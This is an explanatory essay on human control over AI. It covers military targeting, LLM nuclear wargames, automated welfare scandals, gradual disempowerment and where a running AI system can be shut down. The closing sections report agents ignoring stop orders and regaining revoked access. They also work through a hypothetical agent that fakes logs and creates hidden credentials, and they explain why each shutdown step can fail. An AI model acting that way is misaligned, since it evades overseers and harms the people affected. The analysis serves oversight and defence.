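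The formal role of people may be shrinking too. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a company blog post, summarises a June 2026 Bloomberg report on an unreleased revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine. According to this second-hand account, commanders could monitor and veto strikes that AI initiates, instead of approving each strike in advance as before. If this is accurate, a strike would go ahead even if the commander was distracted.

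Feldstein also thinks that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. Wiener had a similar fear about a machine that wins on points, but in this case people chose the wrong measure of success.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ somewhat. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, whose reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI.

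Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the basic error was an outdated military record. The site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated its entry, and the mistake passed through the rest of the process. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review also blamed staffing cuts and old satellite images, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

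Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month. The Russian state media outlet RT, in *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, also reported Amodei as saying that the strike did not cross the company's limits on military use.

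Even if both companies are right, the reliance on AI could still have contributed. Software can work as its makers intended and still pass on a false record, and a person can approve the result without checking it. People also make such errors without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed human error. AI may change how many old records a military can act on in a day and how much time anyone has to question each one.

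Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. The few checks that exist are not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the AI reduced it. This cannot prove that the AI caused the increase, because other parts of a military campaign can change at the same time.

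### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later asked the companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to relax its usual policies for military customers, but it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, but that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

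The Pentagon's objection was about who makes the rules. Officials feared that Anthropic might disapprove of particular operations and try to restrict its products. The official who spoke to NOTUS said the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. The argument is serious because voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, and a military that depends on a product has reason to worry if the seller can withdraw it during a war.

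The weakness of the Pentagon's position is that "lawful" allows so much. CNN reports that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limits on where they can use AI in choosing and attacking targets. Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Anthropic's contract terms were therefore the clearest prohibition on using Claude in such weapons. The dispute concerned future uses, since the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

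Neither side gave way. Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain after Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. According to the Congressional Research Service, a district court temporarily blocked these measures on 26 March 2026, but an appeals court ruling on 8 April undid the block. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June memorandum required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use.

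The US government did guard its power in this dispute, but it did so against a supplier, to keep the option of giving more decisions to machines.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave as leaders or advisers in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games in which each side led a fictional nuclear power. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

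On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and did not tell the opponent that this was an accident.

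At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy a country. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those the accident rule had pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it had chosen.

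GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A government that tested the model only without deadlines could have concluded that it was restrained. But Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios.

The rules of the game probably account for part of the escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, so a player that made concessions would usually lose ground, and a large enough lead won the game. The models also had no real population to protect. There were only 21 games, and none had human players for comparison. The results show that these models will readily use nuclear weapons in a game that rewards escalation, but not how likely a model would be to recommend a real attack.

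Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a simpler and much larger test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation in a crisis, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Eight models chose from a fixed list of actions and answered every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

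The gap between 2% and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because the 2% is a share of single answers and the 95% is a share of whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47% of games would include at least one. The rules, the deadlines and the way each move provoked the next may explain the remaining gap between 47% and 95%.

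Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' advice depended on which country they were advising. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias. The study had no correct answers or human responses to compare with. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier war game between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

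The models' inconsistency may matter more to a leader who wants advice than their average aggressiveness, because a leader who asks once can't tell that the model might give different advice if asked again. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others.

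## Decisions in civil administration

Governments have promised much less about keeping humans in control of decisions on benefit claims, tax assessments and fraud charges than about keeping them in control of nuclear weapons. Officials make millions of these administrative decisions, and a single mistake is rarely reported in the news, so a machine can take over most of the work without any minister deciding that it should.

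### How an adviser becomes the decider

In a hypothetical benefits office, 20 officials each decide 15 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves 32 minutes for each case. The office buys software that reads every claim and recommends a decision. At first the officials treat its recommendations as a second opinion.

Then a recession raises the number of claims from 300 to 600 a day. The officials keep up by accepting the recommendation whenever a case looks easy. The finance ministry notices that the same staff now handle twice the work, and cuts their number to 10. Each official now has 60 cases a day, or eight minutes per case.

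Next, a manager who worries about inconsistent decisions asks officials to write a reason whenever they overrule the software, but not when they agree with it. If each reason takes 20 minutes to write and six of the 60 recommendations are wrong, correcting them all takes two hours, a quarter of the day. An official who does this falls behind colleagues who correct nothing.

By now officials overrule the software less and less, a misleading statistic that looks like proof of the software's accuracy and helps to justify further cuts. After some years the experienced staff have retired, and their successors have never decided a claim without a recommendation. If the software fails, the office has too few people to do the work by hand, and those who remain may not know how.

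Nobody in this scenario intended to give the software authority, and nobody asked voters about it. The rules still require an official to decide. Real governments have sometimes moved faster, removing officials from the decision in one step.

### Robodebt

The Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt sought to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

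The system decided who owed money and how much, using simple arithmetic. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office had a figure for the whole year. The system divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. For someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was then unemployed for six months, averaging gives A$1,000 for each fortnight of the year, so this person seems to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The method is accurate for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have irregular earnings.

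A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in one phase of the scheme, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Recipients were largely responsible for proving the system wrong, sometimes with six-year-old payslips. Staff could not always help. The law blog barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces testimony about an official who said, "The computer is initiating these calls and they can't be overridden."

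The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for almost three more years, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts. It did so despite warnings. LSJ reports that the social services department said in early 2015 that the law might need to change, and that the commission found the proposal put to Cabinet misleading. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled against income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but each ruling settled only the case at hand, so the government could lose a case and still continue the scheme. The government also had a financial reason to continue. The minister had put the scheme forward as a budget measure, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme notes, so ending it meant giving up expected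 savings.

In June 2026 a court approved the largest class action settlement in Australian history, for victims of the Robodebt scheme. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the unlawful debts it raised.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

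The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty found that people of other nationalities received higher risk scores, as DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports.

The model's scores therefore determined which families came under suspicion. The authority expected officials to assess the flagged cases and weed out mistakes, according to IFLScience's *The AI that led to children being rehomed*. This formally kept a human in the loop, but the officials did not learn why the model had given a family a high score, so they had little basis for challenging it. Politico's *Netherlands* (2022) reports that the authorities penalised families "over a mere suspicion of fraud".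 According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly on low incomes, faced false accusations.

Politico reports that Chermaine Leysner received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008. The public learned about the algorithm in 2019, and the government resigned in January 2021.

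The law was one reason for the delay. The tax authority held that even a small error could cost a family its whole allowance for the year, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Many families who appealed therefore lost, which made the accusations look sound. A more accurate model would have accused fewer innocent people, but under that rule a family could still have lost its whole allowance over a small error.

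### MiDAS

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan introduced MiDAS, a $47 million computer system for unemployment insurance. The system decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Michigan Public (2015) reported that it replaced human adjudicators. For almost two years the state did not require an official to look at a fraud finding before acting on it.

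MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state checked some of them and found that 93% were wrong. That figure covers only findings the computer made, according to Associated Press (2017). In a wider review of about 28,000 fraud cases from the same years, the state reversed about 47.5% of those it reviewed in early 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

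A fault in importing data was partly responsible. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS often accused people without having all the information it needed.

An accused person could appeal to a judge, but the courts could not keep up, and the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal, Michigan Public (2016) reports, but many people never received a notice and so didn't know they had anything to appeal. The state also gained from the accusations, as a fund made up mostly of fraud fines grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

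Staff began checking the findings in late 2015, after about two years, but replacing the software took far longer. Steve Gray, a law professor who had helped expose the false accusations, became head of the agency in 2019. He said that the low share of jobless people receiving benefits "was baked into the system", Bridge Michigan reports. Yet in December 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) still described the system as due for replacement. MiDAS probably stayed in use because it also processed ordinary claims, so the state could not turn it off without a replacement.

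### What carries over to modern AI

These were simple systems. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who said Robodebt was not technically AI. The royal commission described fixed business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

A modern model would probably avoid the crudest of these mistakes. It can detect from a payslip that someone worked for only half the year and generate a question about it. But this flexibility makes it tempting to use AI for decisions that can't be reduced to fixed rules, such as whether a family's explanation is believable.

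Errors may also become harder to challenge. Robodebt repeated the same mistake, so one legal argument could invalidate hundreds of thousands of debts. A language model can err in different ways in different cases, so proving that it misjudged one file shows little about whether it misjudged others. The royal commission recommended that governments publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. That works well for a simple formula like Robodebt's, which divided by 26, but publishing the weights of a frontier model would not tell an outsider why it refused a claim. The model can write a fluent explanation, but this may not describe the real cause.

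Better technology does little to change the incentives. Governments expected savings from Robodebt and collected fines through MiDAS, while the people best placed to spot the errors were poor, scattered and often unaware that the accusations against them were automated.

### Experiments on deference

Automation bias would make this drift easier, but experiments have not always found it. In three linked experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They followed the prediction no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source. This selective trust did not appear in the third experiment,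 which tested 1,345 civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers received advice from a mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed advice that matched their own judgement, and did not trust the system blindly. Explaining the advice had no effect on their trust.

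Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military AI, did find automation bias in a 2024 experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft. The bias appeared mainly among people who knew a little about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to AI, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If this holds for officials, a short training course could make them trust AI too much.

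These results are reassuring about individuals but less so about offices, because a participant in an experiment usually judges only a few cases, has the contrary evidence at hand and faces no penalty for disagreeing. The officials in the imaginary benefits office would defer even if they distrusted the software, because disagreeing takes 20 minutes that they don't have. Selective trust is also a poor safeguard, since an official who already suspects foreigners of fraud is unlikely to correct a model that gives foreigners higher scores.

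### Albania's AI minister

Albania openly proposed to hand decisions to an AI system. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system with a woman's face and voice, as a government minister. According to Firstpost, Rama said the ministries would gradually transfer responsibility for awarding public contracts to Diella. The aim was to end corruption by taking the decision away from people who could accept a bribe. The promise was attractive because, as with an independent central bank, it would limit politicians' power to intervene.

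There is little sign so far that Diella has received this power. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that in February 2026 Diella was still technically a chatbot, and that an IT expert saw no public evidence of autonomous decisions. The actor whose face and voice the government used is suing it for €1 million. The people who build and run an AI minister can also still take bribes. Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging contracts for a criminal group. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), Diella's own development was not among those contracts, and the investigation was still under way in August.

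*Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that Rama presented a new procurement system on 17 November 2026. Technology will support every stage while people keep making the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026), a government publication. Rama said the government was only now ready to start building the system. Diella is to draw on more than 40 public registers to keep a file on each business. It will also oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026).

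This is less than was originally promised, but Diella could still have a lot of influence. Technical specifications can rule out most bidders before anyone compares prices. And in a country where many people suspect officials of corruption, an official may have to explain rejecting Diella's assessment but can blame Diella after accepting it. "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot," joked an observer quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister*.

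Governments are also bringing AI into lawmaking. The Albanian government expected 83 AI assistants for members of parliament to be working by the end of 2026, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*. The assistants would brief members on missed sessions and suggest responses in debates. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an office that would use AI to help draft and update legislation, and the government hoped to make the process up to 70% faster. People still pass the laws in both countries, but someone who reads only a summary of a debate or a finished draft of a bill may never learn what the AI system left out.

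### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a whole civilisation could drift in this way, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also stay on course because they need human work and thought.
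3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Failures spread. A company that grows rich by replacing workers, for example, can use its money to influence the law.
6. If many systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps even to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could be permanent.

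The argument for including governments is that rulers depend on the people they rule. Most states need taxes from people's work, and even dictators need police and soldiers, who may refuse an order. Officials also apply the law with some discretion. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which has less need to listen to its citizens. Robodebt supports the point about discretion, because an official calculating each debt by hand would have had a chance to notice an absurd one and hold it back. Automation removed that chance for hundreds of thousands of debts.

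The claim that states serve people mainly because states need their work is more doubtful. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, partly because pensioners vote. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that Norway built its institutions before it found oil. Much depends on whether institutions that developed while states needed their citizens' work would survive once states no longer needed it.

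### Elections, courts and leaders who want control

Voters can remove a government that lets automated systems harm people, but elections are a slow and blunt way to correct an administrative system, because they decide many issues at once and the victims are usually a minority. Australia's governing coalition won the May 2019 election while Robodebt was still running. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare affair, and two months later the prime minister's party again won the most seats. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue while politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

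Courts have a better record. The Australian government stopped relying on income averaging in the same month it conceded a test case in the Federal Court, and class actions later won compensation. But this protection is limited, as in Michigan, where 26,000 people were waiting for an appeal hearing. The protection would weaken further if courts also relied on AI, because a judge who used a similar model to check an agency's decision might repeat the agency's mistake.

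Leaders who want to keep control have reasons both to use AI and to limit it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that machines, if successfully controlled, do not build rival power bases or challenge authority out of conviction. A president who replaces stubborn officials with obedient software gains power, and citizens lose the protection those officials gave them by resisting. The president would be in danger later if nobody in government could still tell good advice from bad.

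Kulveit and colleagues reply to a broader version of these objections, which holds that the economy, the state and culture would keep one another in check. They argue that relying on one system to repair another can move the problem from one to the other. For example, if AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone with payments, people have an income but depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

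*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. That is a substantial assumption, because a series of scandals larger than Robodebt might lead governments to halt the process. The three benefits scandals ended in apologies, reviews or compensation, so they are good evidence that automation can weaken people's influence for years, but poor evidence that the loss would be permanent. However, people exposed and repaired the damage through courts, newspapers and legal aid groups that did not depend on the machines at fault.

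Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries and companies that ignore them would gain an advantage, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A single agency has an easier task. It could regularly send a random sample of cases to officials who cannot see the software's recommendations, then compare their decisions with the software's. This would reveal errors that go unnoticed when officials rarely overrule the software, and give some staff practice in deciding cases themselves.

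## Where a running AI system can be stopped

Suppose a benefits agency finds that its AI system is wrongly stopping people's payments. The agency could lock its staff out of the software or take away the system's password for the payments database. The company that runs the model could close the agency's account. If none of that worked, a data centre could switch off the machines, and a utility could cut the electricity to the building.

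Feldgoise and colleagues call the places where a running AI system can be stopped "intervention levels". Each level has an owner, not necessarily the AI's developer, with the technical means to carry out a shutdown. The owner can often act narrowly or broadly. For example, a network company can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

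### From the user's account to the power line

Most of these switches work within minutes once the owner decides to use them. They differ more in what else they disable and what they might fail to stop.

| Place | Who holds the switch | Likely speed | What else it disables | What might keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User access | The company offering the service | Seconds | Little, if it blocks one user | An agent that can use another account or model |
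| Credentials | Whoever issued the passwords and keys | Seconds for each known key | Other software that uses the same keys | An agent with keys nobody knows about |
| Model service | Whoever runs the model, often its developer | Minutes | The work of every customer using that model | Copies that others run, and programs the agent has already started |
| Cloud account | The customer or the cloud provider | Minutes | The customer's other software and data | Anything in a different account |
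| Network | The data centre, internet carriers and exchanges | Minutes at one site, much longer across many companies | Every service that shares the connection | The model itself, cut off from the outside |
| Data centre | Its operator | Minutes, if staff are on site | Other customers' machines, if the cut is broad | Copies in other buildings |
| Electricity supply | The utility or grid operator | Minutes, once it agrees to act | Possibly other users of the same line | The data centre, on backup power |

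Ending the program that runs an AI agent doesn't depend on the model's response. An instruction to stop is only more text for the model to process, and the model may fail to follow it. Fortune (2026) describes how Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk, although she had told it not to act without her approval. It ignored her repeated instructions to stop, so she had to do "the digital equivalent of pulling the plug", which worked.

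Companies already sell switches for stopping AI agents. Scribner reports that an operator can use Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but this can only be true of credentials the product has on record and controls.

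That limit matters because an agent may find other ways to get access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company revoked its agents' credentials in early July 2026, but that the agents regained internet access within days and the company did not begin stopping the runs until 19 July.

Whoever runs the model can stop an agent more directly by ending its computation. Under the procedure OpenAI adopted after that incident, responders who receive an alert about an agent must pause its activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is a sensible default because responders must pause the agent if they are still unsure. But an agent that acts every two seconds could take 900 actions in that time. Scribner reports that OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

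Suspending a cloud account stops all the machines that a customer rents through it. If the model and its harness both run there, this stops them together. But an organisation may keep its databases and website in the same account. If the benefits agency suspended its account to stop a faulty AI system, it might also stop payments to everyone.

Disconnecting the network leaves the model running but unable to reach anything outside. Investigators may prefer this to a power cut because it preserves the contents of the machines' memory. It works well for one building with a few known connections but very badly for the whole world. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, considers shutting down the global internet to contain an AI system that has spread widely, in a paper on extreme cases. He concludes that this would severely disrupt essential functions and probably would not fully work, because the internet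 has so many alternative routes. He also considers specialised AI programs that would hunt down the rogue system, which would be more targeted but are speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

People inside a data centre can stop everything in it. On 1 March 2026, unidentified objects struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power to the building and to its generators, and five hours after the strike Amazon was still waiting for permission to turn it back on, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by ‘objects’* (2026) adds that the authorities eventually cut power to two clusters. The firefighters had physical access to the equipment, and the emergency was obvious. Even so, a model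 with another copy in a different country could have kept running there.

### A fine-tuned agent on rented machines

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges these measures in six escalating steps. Responders start with monitoring and cut the grid supply only when everything else has failed. The paper focuses mostly on a moderately dangerous system running on machines that people can identify. Colgan and colleagues reason that authorities might quickly disregard the legal and organisational obstacles if a system threatened civilisation.

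In the paper's main scenario, a developer licenses a closed frontier model to a mid-sized firm. The firm fine-tunes the model (trains it further) for commercial cyber operations. It runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, which provides space, power and network connections to many customers.

Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people defending against it. The six steps would go roughly as follows.

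1. **Monitoring** fails because the agent gives the firm false logs, which show nothing wrong.
2. **Revoking credentials** fails because the agent has created more of them under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list.
3. **Shutting down the model** fails because the licence gives the developer no operational control over the fine-tuned agent or the machines it runs on.
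4. **Shutting down the facility** could work, but the data centre's operator must learn which machines to stop and be willing to cut off a paying customer whose records look normal.
5. **Forcing a network disconnection** means reaching every company that provides a connection. One missed route can leave the agent online.
6. **Disconnecting the grid** leaves the building running on its backup power.

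The fourth step is the most promising. Once the operator believes the warning, a technician could switch off the leased machines in minutes without affecting anyone else's. A court could order an unwilling operator to act, but Colgan and colleagues warn that this would take time.

The firm could also stop its own agent, since it leases the machines, but it has no reason to do so while it believes the logs. However, the agent may not have falsified the records of every organisation it attacked, and a hospital that traced an intrusion to the firm could show the firm its evidence. The scenario is therefore most dangerous when the victims cannot trace the attack, or when the firm would rather not know about it because it is earning consulting fees. An honest firm with a good way of receiving outside complaints might end the incident at once.

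Even after a successful shutdown, several hundred organisations would have to change passwords and remove intruding programs. Someone would also have to confirm that the agent had stopped. Feldgoise and colleagues list how to confirm this among the questions to settle before ordering a shutdown, along with where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption and how to reach the owner. The firm's own logs would be worthless as confirmation. The data centre's measurements of power use and network traffic would be better, provided the agent could not alter those as well.

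### Why the grid is the weakest backstop

Data centres are built to keep running when the grid fails, so cutting power at the grid is very different from cutting it inside the building, as the firefighters did. When the supply falters, batteries take over almost instantly and power the machines until diesel generators start. Some sites use a spinning flywheel instead of batteries. An engineer who designs such systems writes in Power Magazine that the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

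Colgan and colleagues note that in two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. This has been tested on a large scale in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line there. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six voltage dips within 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* counts 60 sites. Many had controls that typically disconnect a site from the grid after three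 dips in a minute and keep it off until somebody reconnects it by hand. As a result, about 1,260 megawatts of demand did not return to the grid for hours.

The second event was larger. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a part on another Virginia line failed, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The sudden fall in demand raised the grid voltage, which caused a second group to switch about a minute later. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of demand on the regional grid. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

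These events are good evidence that a data centre can run for at least a few hours without grid power. They are weaker evidence about a long, deliberate cut, because the data centres disconnected themselves, as NERC points out about the first event, and could have reconnected at any time. If a utility kept the supply off, an agent could keep working until the generators ran out of fuel, and a fuel delivery would extend that time.

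The US government relies on data centres' ability to run without grid power. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on backup generators so that residents would have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

Some new data centres will barely need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply. Their announced capacity is about 10.6 gigawatts, almost three times the demand that moved to backup power in Virginia in July 2026. It may not all be built, and one large project in New Mexico may face years of delay after an official rejected its gas pipeline. Off-grid sites can also have backups. When a small one in Virginia lost its gas turbines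 for 24 hours, it ran on diesel generators. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines are powering the expansion of that company's huge site.

Suddenly cutting power to a data centre can also disturb the grid. In the 2026 event, operators had to reduce generation quickly and took nine minutes to bring the balance between supply and demand back within the required limits. PJM, the regional grid operator, says the event had no significant effect on reliability. Engineers could prepare for a planned disconnection, but the risk would grow if a government cut off many large data centres at once because it did not know which one held the agent.

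The essay *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues that such measures are most relevant when dangerous AI depends on large, concentrated and visible sites. Training a frontier model usually requires such sites. But Colgan and colleagues point out that running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to see. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) also reports that a court-ordered disconnection might take so long that an AI agent could copy itself elsewhere first.

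Reducing a data centre's power, rather than cutting it off, may become a more practical way to control AI. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) describes data centres whose software can adjust their power use within seconds to minutes, without a human operator. The software is designed to help the grid at busy times, but an operator could in principle use the same controls to throttle a suspicious AI system. This would work only if the operator were willing to do it and the AI system had not taken over the software.

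### When unplugging is enough

Vermeer describes a local cutoff as "probably technically trivial", which is true in many cases. It was true of Yue's runaway email agent, and it is true of most faulty chatbots and office assistants, because their owners know where they run and nothing essential depends on them. There is no need to involve a utility in stopping these systems.

Another reason for optimism about shutdown is that an agent needs a model, a harness, credentials, a network connection and electricity all at once, so defenders may need to remove only one of them. Suppose defenders have three switches, any one of which would stop the agent, and each works 80% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

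Colgan and colleagues explain why the failures may not be independent. They list four reasons why the earlier steps on the ladder might fail:

- The developer is unwilling to act.
- The developer is unable to act.
- The agent has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it.
- People cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

A capable system could bring about all four by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people involved. If false logs kept everyone from using the switches in 5% of incidents, and the switches otherwise worked as before, the chance of total failure would rise from 0.8% to about 5.8%. An independent source of information would help much more than a fourth switch of the same kind, which would barely help because nobody would use it in those incidents either.

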